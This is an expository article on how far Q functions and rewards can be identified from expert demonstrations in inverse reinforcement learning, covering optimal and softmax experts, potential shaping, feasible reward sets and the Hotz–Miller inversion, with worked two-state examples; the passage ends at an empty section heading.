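# Identifiability of Q functions from expert demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

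## Q functions, rewards and what demonstrations record

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a decision maker is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a number for each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. People can do many tasks for which nobody knows how to write down the reward, so researchers collect demonstrations from an expert and infer the reward from the expert's choices. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, cited in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

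Much of this work uses the Q function as an intermediate step. Q(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, usually the best one. Anyone who has the right Q function can rank the actions in a state and calculate how much expected reward a mistake would lose. Demonstrations show which action the expert took, but not what that action or the alternatives were worth. Identifiability concerns how much of the Q function a researcher can still recover from them.

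### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition law P, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. A reward that arrives one period later counts γ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

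The value V(s) of a state s under a given policy is the expected sum of the reward now, γ times the next period's reward, γ² times the reward after that, and so on. Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is Q(s,a) − V(s). The Q values in a state can be split into gaps and a level. A gap is the difference between the Q values of two actions. The level is the part that all the Q values share, so changing it shifts them all equally and leaves the gaps unchanged.

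An optimal expert always takes an action with the highest Q value, so V(s) is the largest Q(s,a), and the Q values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max Q(s',a') ]

The maximum is over the actions a' in the next state, and E averages over next states under P. For a known reward, this equation has exactly one solution. Substituting any two candidate Q functions into the right-hand side gives two new functions whose largest difference is at most γ times the original largest difference, so repeated substitution converges to the same function from any starting guess.

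A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always do what their names suggest. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0. An agent that stays in B forever gets Q(B,stay) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving from A to B delays those rewards by one period, so Q(A,move) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A and moving there from B both leave the agent one period away from that value of 9, so Q(A,stay) = Q(B,move) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The gap between the two actions is 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B.

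### Experts whose choices vary

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion a given optimal policy optimises, and solved some simple cases. Economists and machine-learning researchers later came to the question separately. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, the economist Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem because he inferred the costs Zurcher was weighing from observed mileages and replacements. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine-learning researchers Ng and Russell (2000) looked for rewards that could explain natural behaviour or help a machine learn a skill from an expert. They found that a large set of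 reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

Zurcher's record also shows why the ordinary Bellman equation is a poor model of real experts. If mileage were the whole state of a bus, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same threshold mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Adding a random error to the threshold rule after deriving it would improve the fit, but Rust objected that the model would then assume an optimising agent who randomly fails to optimise. He instead supposed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the odometer did not show, and included this private knowledge in the decision problem.

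In the resulting model the agent sees a fresh shock ε(a) for each action in each period. It receives r(s,a) + ε(a), and so takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). An outsider who sees only s finds the choices random. Economists usually let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−(x − ν))), where ν sets the location. The reason is convenience. The probability that several independent Gumbel variables all lie below x is the product of such terms, which comes to

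exp(−exp(−(x − log Σ exp(ν))))

and this is a Gumbel distribution again, with location log Σ exp(ν). If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, the best available total therefore has the expected value

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)),

where the sum runs over the actions. This is the log-sum-exp of the Q values, a smooth stand-in for the maximum: it is never below the largest Q value and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. Choice probabilities come out of the same algebra. The density of one action's total at x, times the probability that every rival lies below x, is a fixed fraction of the density of the maximum at x. That fraction is the probability that the action wins:

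π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a'))

Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax rule and economists call it the multinomial logit. With the log-sum-exp in place of the maximum, the Bellman equation becomes the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')) ]

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning counterpart, has no hidden shocks. Its agent chooses probabilities directly, and on top of the reward it collects the entropy of its own policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state the agent picks the probabilities q(a) that maximise

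Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a).

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log q(a) = Q(s,a) minus a constant that is the same for every action. The constraint makes this constant log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), which gives the softmax rule. Substituting the rule into the objective cancels the individual Q(s,a) terms and leaves the constant as the value of the state. The entropy-seeking agent therefore satisfies the same soft Bellman equation as the agent with Gumbel shocks.

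Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, completes the proof by showing that the soft Bellman equation, like the ordinary one, has a unique solution. The same reward and discount factor therefore give both agents the same Q function, policy and distribution of trajectories. However many states and actions an observer sees, they cannot distinguish a superintendent with private knowledge from one who likes to randomise. Rawat and Rust, writing partly as economists, find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a policy, and prefer to interpret the entropy term as the expected value of the shocks the observer cannot see.

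The match depends on two conventions. First, the scale of the shocks must equal the weight on entropy. This shared value is a temperature τ. With it, the choice rule becomes exp(Q(s,a)/τ) divided by its sum over actions, and V(s) becomes τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ). As τ falls to zero, the softmax expert becomes the optimal expert, and as τ grows, its choices approach uniform randomness. Second, the shocks must have mean zero. A standard Gumbel variable has mean 0.577, and using it raises every Q value by 0.577γ/(1 − γ), or 5.2 when γ = 0.9, without changing any choice probability.

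For the two-state example, with τ = 1, the two kinds of expert have these Q functions:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q, optimal expert | Q, softmax expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 8.1 | 9.84 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 9 | 10.53 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 10 | 11.53 |
| B | move | A | 0 | 8.1 | 9.84 |

The softmax expert moves out of A 66.5% of the time and stays in B 84.4% of the time. It makes more mistakes than the optimal expert, yet all its Q values are higher because a soft Q value also includes future entropy (or future shocks, in the economists' version). Of the 10.53 for moving out of A, about 6.3 is expected reward. Reading a soft Q value as a forecast of reward therefore overstates the reward, here by two thirds.

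### What the data contain

A set of demonstrations is a list of triples, each giving a state, the action the expert took there, and the next state. It contains no rewards or values. Rust's records were unusually good, with monthly odometer readings for 162 buses and a diary of every repair, but he had no data on operating costs, unexpected breakdowns, or the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down. He could estimate only the sum of these costs as a function of mileage. He also knew the price of an engine replacement from outside the choice data, about $9,500 for the newer buses, and used it to determine parts of the cost function that the choices could not.

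With unlimited demonstrations, a researcher knows the expert's exact choice probabilities in every state the expert visits, and the transition law at every demonstrated pair, meaning every state and action that occur together in the data. The data don't include the discount factor, and researchers often assume a value for it. A quantity is identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Rawat and Rust frame identification as the question of whether the map from the reward, discount factor and transition law to a policy can be inverted. Kang gives the statistical version. If two rewards lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can distinguish them.

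Collecting more demonstrations reduces sampling error, but it does not make the Q function identifiable. From 100 visits to state A, a researcher can estimate the softmax expert's 66.5% choice probability with a standard error of almost five percentage points; 10,000 visits reduce that to about half a point. Even the exact policy in this example consists of only two numbers, the probability of moving in A and the probability of staying in B, while the Q function has four. Adding 5 to both Q values in state A does not change the expert's choice probabilities, and a suitable change in the reward (potential shaping) makes the altered Q function correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same point about rewards, which remain unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They credit the observation to a 1998 paper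 by Russell.

### Every Q function has an implied reward

One might hope that the Bellman equation supplies the missing constraints. When the reward is known it supplies all of them, since only one Q function solves it. When the reward is unknown it supplies none. To see this, solve the equation for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

Here V(s') is the maximum or the log-sum-exp of the Q values in the next state, depending on which expert the researcher assumes. The right-hand side depends only on Q, γ and P, so any table of proposed Q values yields a reward, called its implied reward. The table solves the Bellman equation with that reward, and because the solution is unique, the table is the Q function for that reward. No other reward has this Q function. The two-state example has four Bellman equations, one for each state and action, but each contains its own unknown reward, so some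 choice of rewards satisfies all four for any proposed Q values.

Several papers use this correspondence. To show that a tiny change in reward can flip the optimal action when two actions are tied, *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) changes one Q value slightly and computes the matching reward, rather than changing the reward and working out the new Q values. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves the one-to-one correspondence for soft Q functions and uses it to build an imitation algorithm that searches over Q functions directly and computes the reward afterwards. The correspondence also holds for the ordinary Q function of any fixed policy, optimal or not, because the operator taking Q to r is invertible whenever γ is below 1 (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025).

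The reward may also depend on the next state, as in a gamble that pays only if it wins. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Q function then determines the expected reward of each action, but not the separate reward for each possible next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding result for soft Q functions at any entropy weight. The implied reward is therefore still unique if r(s,a) denotes the expected reward.

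The Bellman equation alone rules out little, as an arbitrary Q table shows. Let Q(A,stay) = 5, Q(A,move) = 2, Q(B,stay) = 0 and Q(B,move) = 3. For an optimal expert, V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the implied rewards are 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 for staying in A, 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 for moving to B, 0 − 2.7 = −2.7 for staying in B and 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 for moving back. These are valid rewards, and an agent who had them would stay in A and collect 0.5 each period, for a discounted total of 5. (Under the soft equation each implied reward is about 0.04 lower, so researchers who report implied rewards have to say which equation they used.) The table is wrong for the expert who heads for B because it predicts that the expert would stay in A. Restrictions on the Q function have to come from the assumed link between Q values and choices, or from prior knowledge of the reward, such as the reward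 for one anchor action in every state.

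## Experts who always take the best action: which Q functions fit

The arbitrary table failed on its ranking of the two actions in A, and for an optimal expert such rankings are all the data can check. Suppose a researcher knows which actions the expert takes in every state. Those actions must have the highest Q value in their state, which is V(s). Every other action may have the same value or a lower one:

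Q(s,a) = V(s) if the expert takes a in s

Q(s,a) = V(s) − ζ(s,a), with ζ(s,a) ≥ 0, for every other action

The slack ζ(s,a) is how much worse the action is than what the expert does. V can be any function of the state, and the slacks can be any non-negative numbers. Every table of this form fits the data, because it is the true Q function for the reward it implies, and the expert's actions are optimal under that reward. In a table of any other form, some action has a higher value than one the expert takes.

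Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derive the same description together with the matching rewards. Substituting the Q values above into the formula for the implied reward gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] − ζ(s,a),

where the slack is zero for the expert's own actions. The part of the reward that contains V is potential shaping, which is why the data leave V free.

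With n states, k actions and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, there are n free values of V and n(k − 1) free slacks. That makes nk unknowns, as many as the table has entries, so the demonstrations fix the signs of the slacks but don't reduce the number of unknowns. The sign constraints still exclude most tables. If the entries were independent random draws, the expert's action would have the highest value in every state with probability 1/kⁿ, which is 1/4 in the two-state example and about one in a million with ten states and four actions. But the remaining tables can differ from each other by any amount in every entry.

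### One set of demonstrations, several Q functions

In the two-state example the expert moves in A and stays in B. With a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, Q(A,move) = 9, Q(B,stay) = 10 and the other two values are 8.1. Now change Q(A,stay) and nothing else. As long as it does not exceed 9, V(A) is still 9, and the implied rewards of the other three choices stay the same because they depend on Q(A,stay) only through V(A). The whole change goes into the reward for staying in A, which is Q(A,stay) − 0.9 × 9:

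| Q(A,stay) | Implied reward of staying in A | Loss from staying once by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| −100 | −108.1 | 109 |

An agent with a reward of 0.8 for staying in A could collect a total of 8 by staying forever, but moving to B is worth 9, so it moves. An agent that loses 108.1 by staying also moves. In the last three rows moving is strictly best, so the records are the same however long they run, even though a mistake in A loses over a thousand times more in the last row than in the second. Metelli and colleagues (2021) make the general point that an observer who sees the expert play an action can conclude that the action is optimal, but can't judge how suboptimal the others are.

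The values of demonstrated actions are no more certain than those of undemonstrated ones. If V(A) rises to 50 while V(B) stays at 10, the implied reward for moving out of A becomes 50 − 9 = 41, and the reward for moving back can be at most 10 − 45 = −35. An agent with these rewards still moves in A and stays in B.

### Ties

If the expert sometimes moves in A and sometimes stays, both actions must have the highest value, so Q(A,stay) = Q(A,move). This is the only case in which an optimal expert reveals the exact gap between two actions' values, and that gap is always zero. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it matters whether the expert plays an action, not how often. An expert who stays once in 10,000 visits gives the same equation as one who stays half the time.

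That makes the model fragile with real people. After a single slip of the hand or wrong log entry, the researcher infers that two actions have equal Q values, however far apart the values really are, and the set of candidate Q functions can then exclude the right one. Seeing only one of two tied actions does less harm, because the set is then too large but still contains the right Q function.

An action the expert never takes may also be as good as the one they choose, since its slack may be zero. For example, an expert who is indifferent between two routes to work may always take the same one out of habit. A researcher can add the assumption that every slack is strictly positive, which makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, but no amount of data on an optimal expert can confirm it.

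### What a bound on the reward adds

Very large slacks require very large penalties, so a limit on the size of rewards also limits the slacks. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the researcher already knows the demonstrated values V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. Q(A,stay) is the reward for staying plus 8.1 (0.9 × 9), so it lies between 7.1 and 9.1. It also can't exceed V(A), which lowers the upper limit to 9. This range excludes −100 but includes 8.1 and 8.9. If rewards were between 0 and 1, the range would narrow to between 8.1 and 9.

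The same calculation gives more in B. Moving out of B is worth its reward plus 8.1, so Q(B,move) lies between 7.1 and 9.1, while staying is worth 10. A mistake in B therefore costs at least 0.9. The bound has established that moving is strictly worse, which the demonstrations alone could not do. In general, when rewards lie between −R and R, the value of an undemonstrated action satisfies

−R + γ E[V(s')] ≤ Q(s,a) ≤ min( V(s), R + γ E[V(s')] ).

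This formula requires the transition law for an action the expert never took, and the demonstrations do not contain that law. In the example, we get it from the names of the actions.

Most of the narrowing came from knowing the demonstrated values. Without them, rewards between −1 and 1 allow each of the four Q values to lie anywhere from −10 to 10, the full range of a discounted sum of such rewards. The gaps between Q values are limited more tightly, with a slack of at most 2 in A and 3.8 in B. For problems that last a fixed number of periods H, Metelli and colleagues (2023) cap the slack in period h at H − h + 1 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. This cap is too small by a factor of two. In the last period it equals 1, but the expert's action can have a reward of 1 while another has a reward of −1, which gives a slack of 2.

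### Ng and Russell's condition

Long before anyone wrote the set in terms of slacks, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised it by a condition on the reward alone. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give it for rewards that depend on both state and action. Let R_π list the reward the expert gets in each state, and let T_π be the matrix of next-state probabilities under the expert's policy. R_a and T_a are the same objects for an agent who takes action a everywhere. The value of following the expert satisfies V = R_π + γT_πV, so

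V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ R_π,

where I is the identity matrix. Taking action a once and then following the expert is worth R_a + γT_aV. The expert is optimal if and only if no such deviation pays, in any state or for any action:

R_π − R_a + γ (T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ R_π ≥ 0

The left-hand side is V(s) − Q(s,a), written out in terms of rewards. It is the slack, so the condition and the earlier description define the same set. In the two-state example it reduces to two inequalities:

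r(A,stay) ≤ 0.1 r(A,move) + 0.9 r(B,stay)

r(B,move) ≤ 1.9 r(B,stay) − 0.9 r(A,move)

With the original rewards, these inequalities become 0 ≤ 0.9 and 0 ≤ 1.9. The gaps in A and B are the differences between the two sides, 0.9 and 1.9.

Ng and Russell first proved the result for rewards that depend only on the state. R_π and R_a are then the same vector R and cancel, which leaves (T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0. In the example, this means only that the reward in B must be at least as large as the reward in A.

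### Rewards that explain everything

Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies the condition for any expert. If every choice gives a reward of 1, every Q value in the example is 10 and all slacks are zero, so whatever the expert does is optimal. Researchers call such rewards degenerate because they fit the data without distinguishing the expert's behaviour from any other.

Excluding constants does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can disguise them. For example, the rewards could be 0.5 for staying in A, 2.3 for moving to B, 0.3 for staying in B and −1.5 for moving back. The agent is indifferent everywhere, even though these rewards seem to favor B, because both actions have a Q value of 5 in A and 3 in B. Any Q table with equal values within each state is degenerate in this way. This is easy to see from the slacks, which are all zero, but not from the rewards.

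Sometimes only degenerate rewards fit the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert moves in both states, going back and forth forever. If the reward may depend only on the state, the condition requires B to be worth at least as much as A and A at least as much as B, so the two values are equal and the reward is constant. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort state-only problems by whether some reward makes the expert strictly optimal, some non-zero reward makes the expert at best tied, or no reward fits. The last case cannot occur, since a constant reward always fits. Komanduru and Honorio show that no finite sample is enough to settle a problem where the expert can only be tied, because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can change the answer. If the reward may also depend on the action, a reward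 of 1 for every move makes the expert who always moves strictly optimal.

### Choosing one solution

To get a single answer, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. Their method adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the next best one in each state, subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and maximises the result subject to the optimality condition and a limit on the size of each reward. The limit is necessary because doubling all rewards doubles all gaps. The penalty favours simple rewards with few non-zero entries. The problem is linear or piecewise linear, so standard linear-programming software can solve it. Choi and Kim sum the gaps over all alternative actions, not just the next best. They found this more successful, because the original version may fail when several policies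 are optimal.

The example is small enough to solve by hand. With rewards that may depend on the action and lie between −1 and 1, the sum of the two gaps is

2.8 r(B,stay) − 0.8 r(A,move) − r(A,stay) − r(B,move).

Each reward goes to whichever limit increases the sum, unless the penalty outweighs its coefficient, in which case it goes to zero. The solution therefore changes in steps as λ grows:

| Penalty λ | r(A,move) | r(A,stay) | r(B,stay) | r(B,move) | Gap in A | Gap in B |
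|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 to 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| above 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For λ between 1 and 2.8 the method recovers the original reward exactly, and for larger λ it returns the degenerate reward. It recovers the original by luck, because that reward has only one non-zero entry and the penalty favours such rewards. An expert with a reward of 0.8 for staying in A has a gap of 0.1 there but produces the same demonstrations. The program therefore gets the same input and returns the same four rows, none of which contains a gap of 0.1.

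Komanduru and Honorio avoid the degenerate answer in a different way. They require each of the expert's margins, measured on discounted future value, to be at least 1, and then look for the smallest reward that achieves this. For state-only rewards in the example, the reward in A can be anything from −1 to 0, as long as the reward in B is exactly 1 higher, because all these pairs have the same total size. The required margin fixes the gap in each state at 0.9, but V(B) can be anything from 0 to 10. They prove how many samples are enough for the returned reward to make the expert's policy optimal under the true transition law. Every reward in the set does that, including zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover the Q values of other actions.

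Selection rules can still be useful to someone who wants an agent to perform well. Metelli and colleagues (2021) compared several on randomly generated decision problems, including one that picked a reward at random from the estimated set. The random rule improved with more samples, but it did not readily reach the near-zero error of rules that used a criterion such as the largest minimum gap. The experiments measured the value of the learned policy, using rewards that depend only on the state. The results are evidence that some rules work better than others, but they don't show that the gaps those rules select match the expert's.

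### Estimating the whole set

Since any selection rule adds something the data do not contain, Metelli and colleagues (2021) separated the two steps. They call the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal the feasible reward set, and treat an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a rule for picking a member of it. A researcher can then ask how accurately samples determine the set, leaving the choice for later. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the description to problems of fixed length, where rewards and Q values may change from period to period. (Their printed formula for the reward adds the next-state value where it should subtract it.)

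Each feasible reward is the implied reward of one feasible Q function, and the map between them is linear when the expert's policy is fixed. The set of feasible Q functions is simpler than the set of feasible rewards because it requires only that the expert's action have the highest value in each state, whatever the transition law and discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) extends the feasible reward set to an unknown discount factor. Each new discount factor gives a new set of rewards but leaves the set of Q functions unchanged.

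If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, one observation per state determines the feasible Q set exactly. In the example, two observations are enough, and further ones add no information. Samples are needed mainly to learn the transition law, which is used to convert Q values into rewards. Lindner and colleagues illustrate why with a traveller choosing between paths that lead to different objects. A human adviser may prefer a treasure to a carrot but recommend another path because the treasure is hard to reach. The traveller can rank the recommended path first from the advice alone, but can't infer which object the adviser likes better without learning how hard each path is.

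Metelli and colleagues (2023) worked out how much sampling the reward set requires when a researcher can query both the environment and the expert in any state. They count two sets as close if every reward in either has a near neighbour in the other. To achieve an accuracy of ε with probability 1 − δ, in a problem with S states, A actions and H periods, any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

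(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

Sampling all states and actions evenly achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about four times as many samples. But ε measures the error in the boundary of the set, and more samples do not shrink the set to a point.

Adding restrictions to shrink the feasible reward set can make it more sensitive to estimation errors. Metelli and colleagues (2023) prove that when the only restriction is a bound on rewards, a small error in the estimated transition law causes only a small error in the set. This no longer holds if every suboptimal action must also be worse by some minimum margin, a natural way to exclude degenerate rewards, or if rewards must depend only on the state. In one of their examples, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability just above one half, but the estimated probability is just below. The distance between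 the true and estimated reward sets is then at least 1, where rewards range from −1 to 1, however small the error in the probability.

Later work uses the Q description directly. Large problems have too many states to list a value for each, so *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) considers problems in which the Q function is a weighted sum of known features. It first finds the weights for which the expert's actions are best, then converts them into rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a related formulation in which a map turns a value function and an advantage function into a reward. Applying the map to every allowed pair of functions produces the whole feasible set.

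Many users still need a single reward or Q function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which extends feasible sets to demonstrators of declared suboptimality, notes that a solver given only the feasibility constraints may return a degenerate reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. One remedy the paper draws on is to choose a central point of the set. Because the map between rewards and Q functions is linear, averaging the rewards gives the same result as averaging the Q functions. With the demonstrated values known and rewards between −1 and 1, the midpoint of the interval for Q(A,stay) is 8.05, very close to the original 8.1, but it is also 8.05 for the expert whose true value is 8.9.

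## Experts who choose better actions more often: what choice frequencies fix

In the two-state example, moving out of A is worth 9, and an optimal expert always moves, whether staying is worth 8.1 or 8.9. An expert who applied the softmax rule to the same values would stay 28.9% of the time in the first case and 47.5% in the second. The frequency of a mistake depends on the difference in value between the two actions, so a researcher can calculate that difference from the frequency.

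### From frequencies to gaps

With the temperature set to 1, taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the Q values in s. V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for another action b:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The left-hand side contains only choice probabilities, so unlimited data identify every gap in every state the expert visits. Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993). Hotz and Miller wanted to explain how married couples in a 1975 US fertility survey chose contraception, including sterilisation, which is irreversible. Earlier methods solved the whole decision problem again for each trial value of the parameters, which took too much computation for a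 model with so many states. Hotz and Miller instead estimated the choice probabilities from observed frequencies and converted them into differences in value.

Suppose a new expert in the two-state example moves out of A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time. The gap in A is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386 in favour of moving, and the gap in B is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.197 in favour of staying. These calculations don't use the discount factor or the transition law.

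The standard error of the estimated gap between two actions is about 1/√(N p(1 − p)), where N is the number of visits to the state and p is the probability of one of the actions. After 100 visits to each state, the standard error is 0.25 in A and 0.33 in B. If an action has a probability of one in a thousand, estimating the gap with similar precision takes about 10,000 visits. If the action never appears, the estimated gap is infinite.

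### One level per state stays free

The inversion gives differences within a state and nothing else. To see that the rest is really free, take any Q function that fits the expert and any function c(s) of the state, and let Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s). In the softmax rule, every term in state s gains the same factor exp(c(s)), which cancels, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The log-sum-exp rises by exactly c(s), so the new state value is V(s) + c(s). Substituting both into the formula for the implied reward gives

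r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')].

Because the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution, Q̃ is the correct Q function for r̃. The change in reward is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 as a way to alter a reward without altering the best behaviour. (Many papers write it with the opposite sign, as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so their potential Φ is −c.)

Conversely, if two rewards lead to the same softmax policy, their Q functions have the same gaps between actions in each state. The Q functions therefore differ in each state by a single number c(s), which is also the difference between the two state values. Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other shows that the rewards differ by c(s) − γ E[c(s')]. Potential shaping is therefore the only change to r(s,a) that leaves a softmax expert's behaviour unchanged when the transition law, discount factor and temperature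 are known.

Kang credits this result to an econometrics paper, Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). They worked with two periods and noted that the argument extends to any finite number. Once a researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and a reference action's utility today and value tomorrow, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the choices. Fixing those quantities differently gives another set of utilities that fits just as well.

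Cao and colleagues proved the version for an endless problem. For every function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes π the softmax policy and v the state value:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

They also explain the result by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, compared with all nk when the expert is optimal.

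Adding the same constant C in every state is the mildest case, since it changes every reward by (1 − γ)C. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising all Q values by 100 changes each reward by only 1. Rawat and Rust point out that levels are hard to compute even when the reward is known, because a small error in solving the Bellman equation can accompany a large error in the level.

### Two Q functions for the same expert

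The simplest Q table that fits any softmax expert is Q(s,a) = log π(a|s). For the expert with frequencies of 80% and 90%, the next table compares these Q values with a version that adds 5 to both values in B. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Choice | Frequency | Q = log π | Implied reward | Q with 5 added in B | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 20% | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
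| Move from A to B | 80% | −0.223 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −4.723 |
| Stay in B | 90% | −0.105 | −0.105 | 4.895 | 0.395 |
| Move from B to A | 10% | −2.303 | −2.303 | 2.697 | 2.697 |

Both Q functions have gaps of 1.386 and 2.197, but their rewards imply different reasons for the expert's choices. Under the first reward, the expert moves out of A because moving is less unpleasant than staying. Under the second, moving is much more unpleasant than staying, but the expert still moves because B is worth 5 more than A. Leaving B then has the highest immediate reward of the four choices, but the expert rarely does it because it leads back to A.

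A gap is the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted difference in the expected value of the next state, and choice frequencies determine only this sum. Cao and colleagues see this as the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. If two actions lead to the same distribution of next states, the second part is zero and the gap equals the difference in reward. Otherwise, treating the gap as the difference in reward can get even the sign wrong, as it does for the reward of moving out of A in one of the two columns here.

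The first table has a value of zero in both states, because the probabilities in each state sum to one and log 1 = 0. In A, the expert's average reward of −0.5 per period cancels the 0.5 entropy of an 80/20 choice. In B, the average reward is −0.325 and the entropy is 0.325, so they also cancel. Since all future values are zero, the implied reward is log π for any discount factor and transition law.

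This makes log π a trivial solution. It exists for every policy that gives each action some probability, and computing it requires no knowledge of the environment. It is also a good estimate of the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which the data do identify. But reading it as a full Q function is a mistake, because it would then imply that starting in A is exactly as good as starting in B.

The same table shows why choices alone don't reveal how much an expert cares about the future. An agent with a discount factor of zero and a reward of log π behaves exactly like the expert. Magnac and Thesmar credit the general point to Manski (1993), who showed that every dynamic model of this kind has a static model that fits equally well.

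Cao and colleagues call an expert myopic if its state values are all equal, because it can then ignore the future without loss. They argue that many methods tacitly assume such an expert when they make the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic environment this is not generally true, because the probability of an action depends on both its immediate reward and a sum over every possible continuation, which acts as the value of the next state. The expert is myopic only if that sum is the same for every next state.

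### Gaps come in units of the temperature

So far the temperature has been 1. With a general temperature τ, the inversion becomes

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)].

The expert's gaps are 0.693 and 1.099 if τ is 0.5, and 2.773 and 4.394 if τ is 2. Doubling the reward, the Q function and the temperature together doubles both sides of the soft Bellman equation and leaves Q/τ unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. We therefore can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether an expert is careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake.

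If the temperature is the same in both states, the ratio of the gaps is still identified. A mistake in B loses 1.585 times as much value as one in A. But if the expert is more attentive in one state than in the other, even this ratio is unknown. Magnac and Thesmar note that underidentification would increase in this way if the shock distribution depended on the state.

Setting τ to 1 is therefore a choice of units. It does not change the ranking of actions in a state, but a researcher cannot compare a gap of 1.386 with a cost in dollars, or with the gap of another expert who may be more or less careful. If two actions led to the same next state and their rewards differed by a known amount, such as a price, the researcher could determine the unit, because the gap between the actions equals that amount.

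### How demonstrations compare with other data

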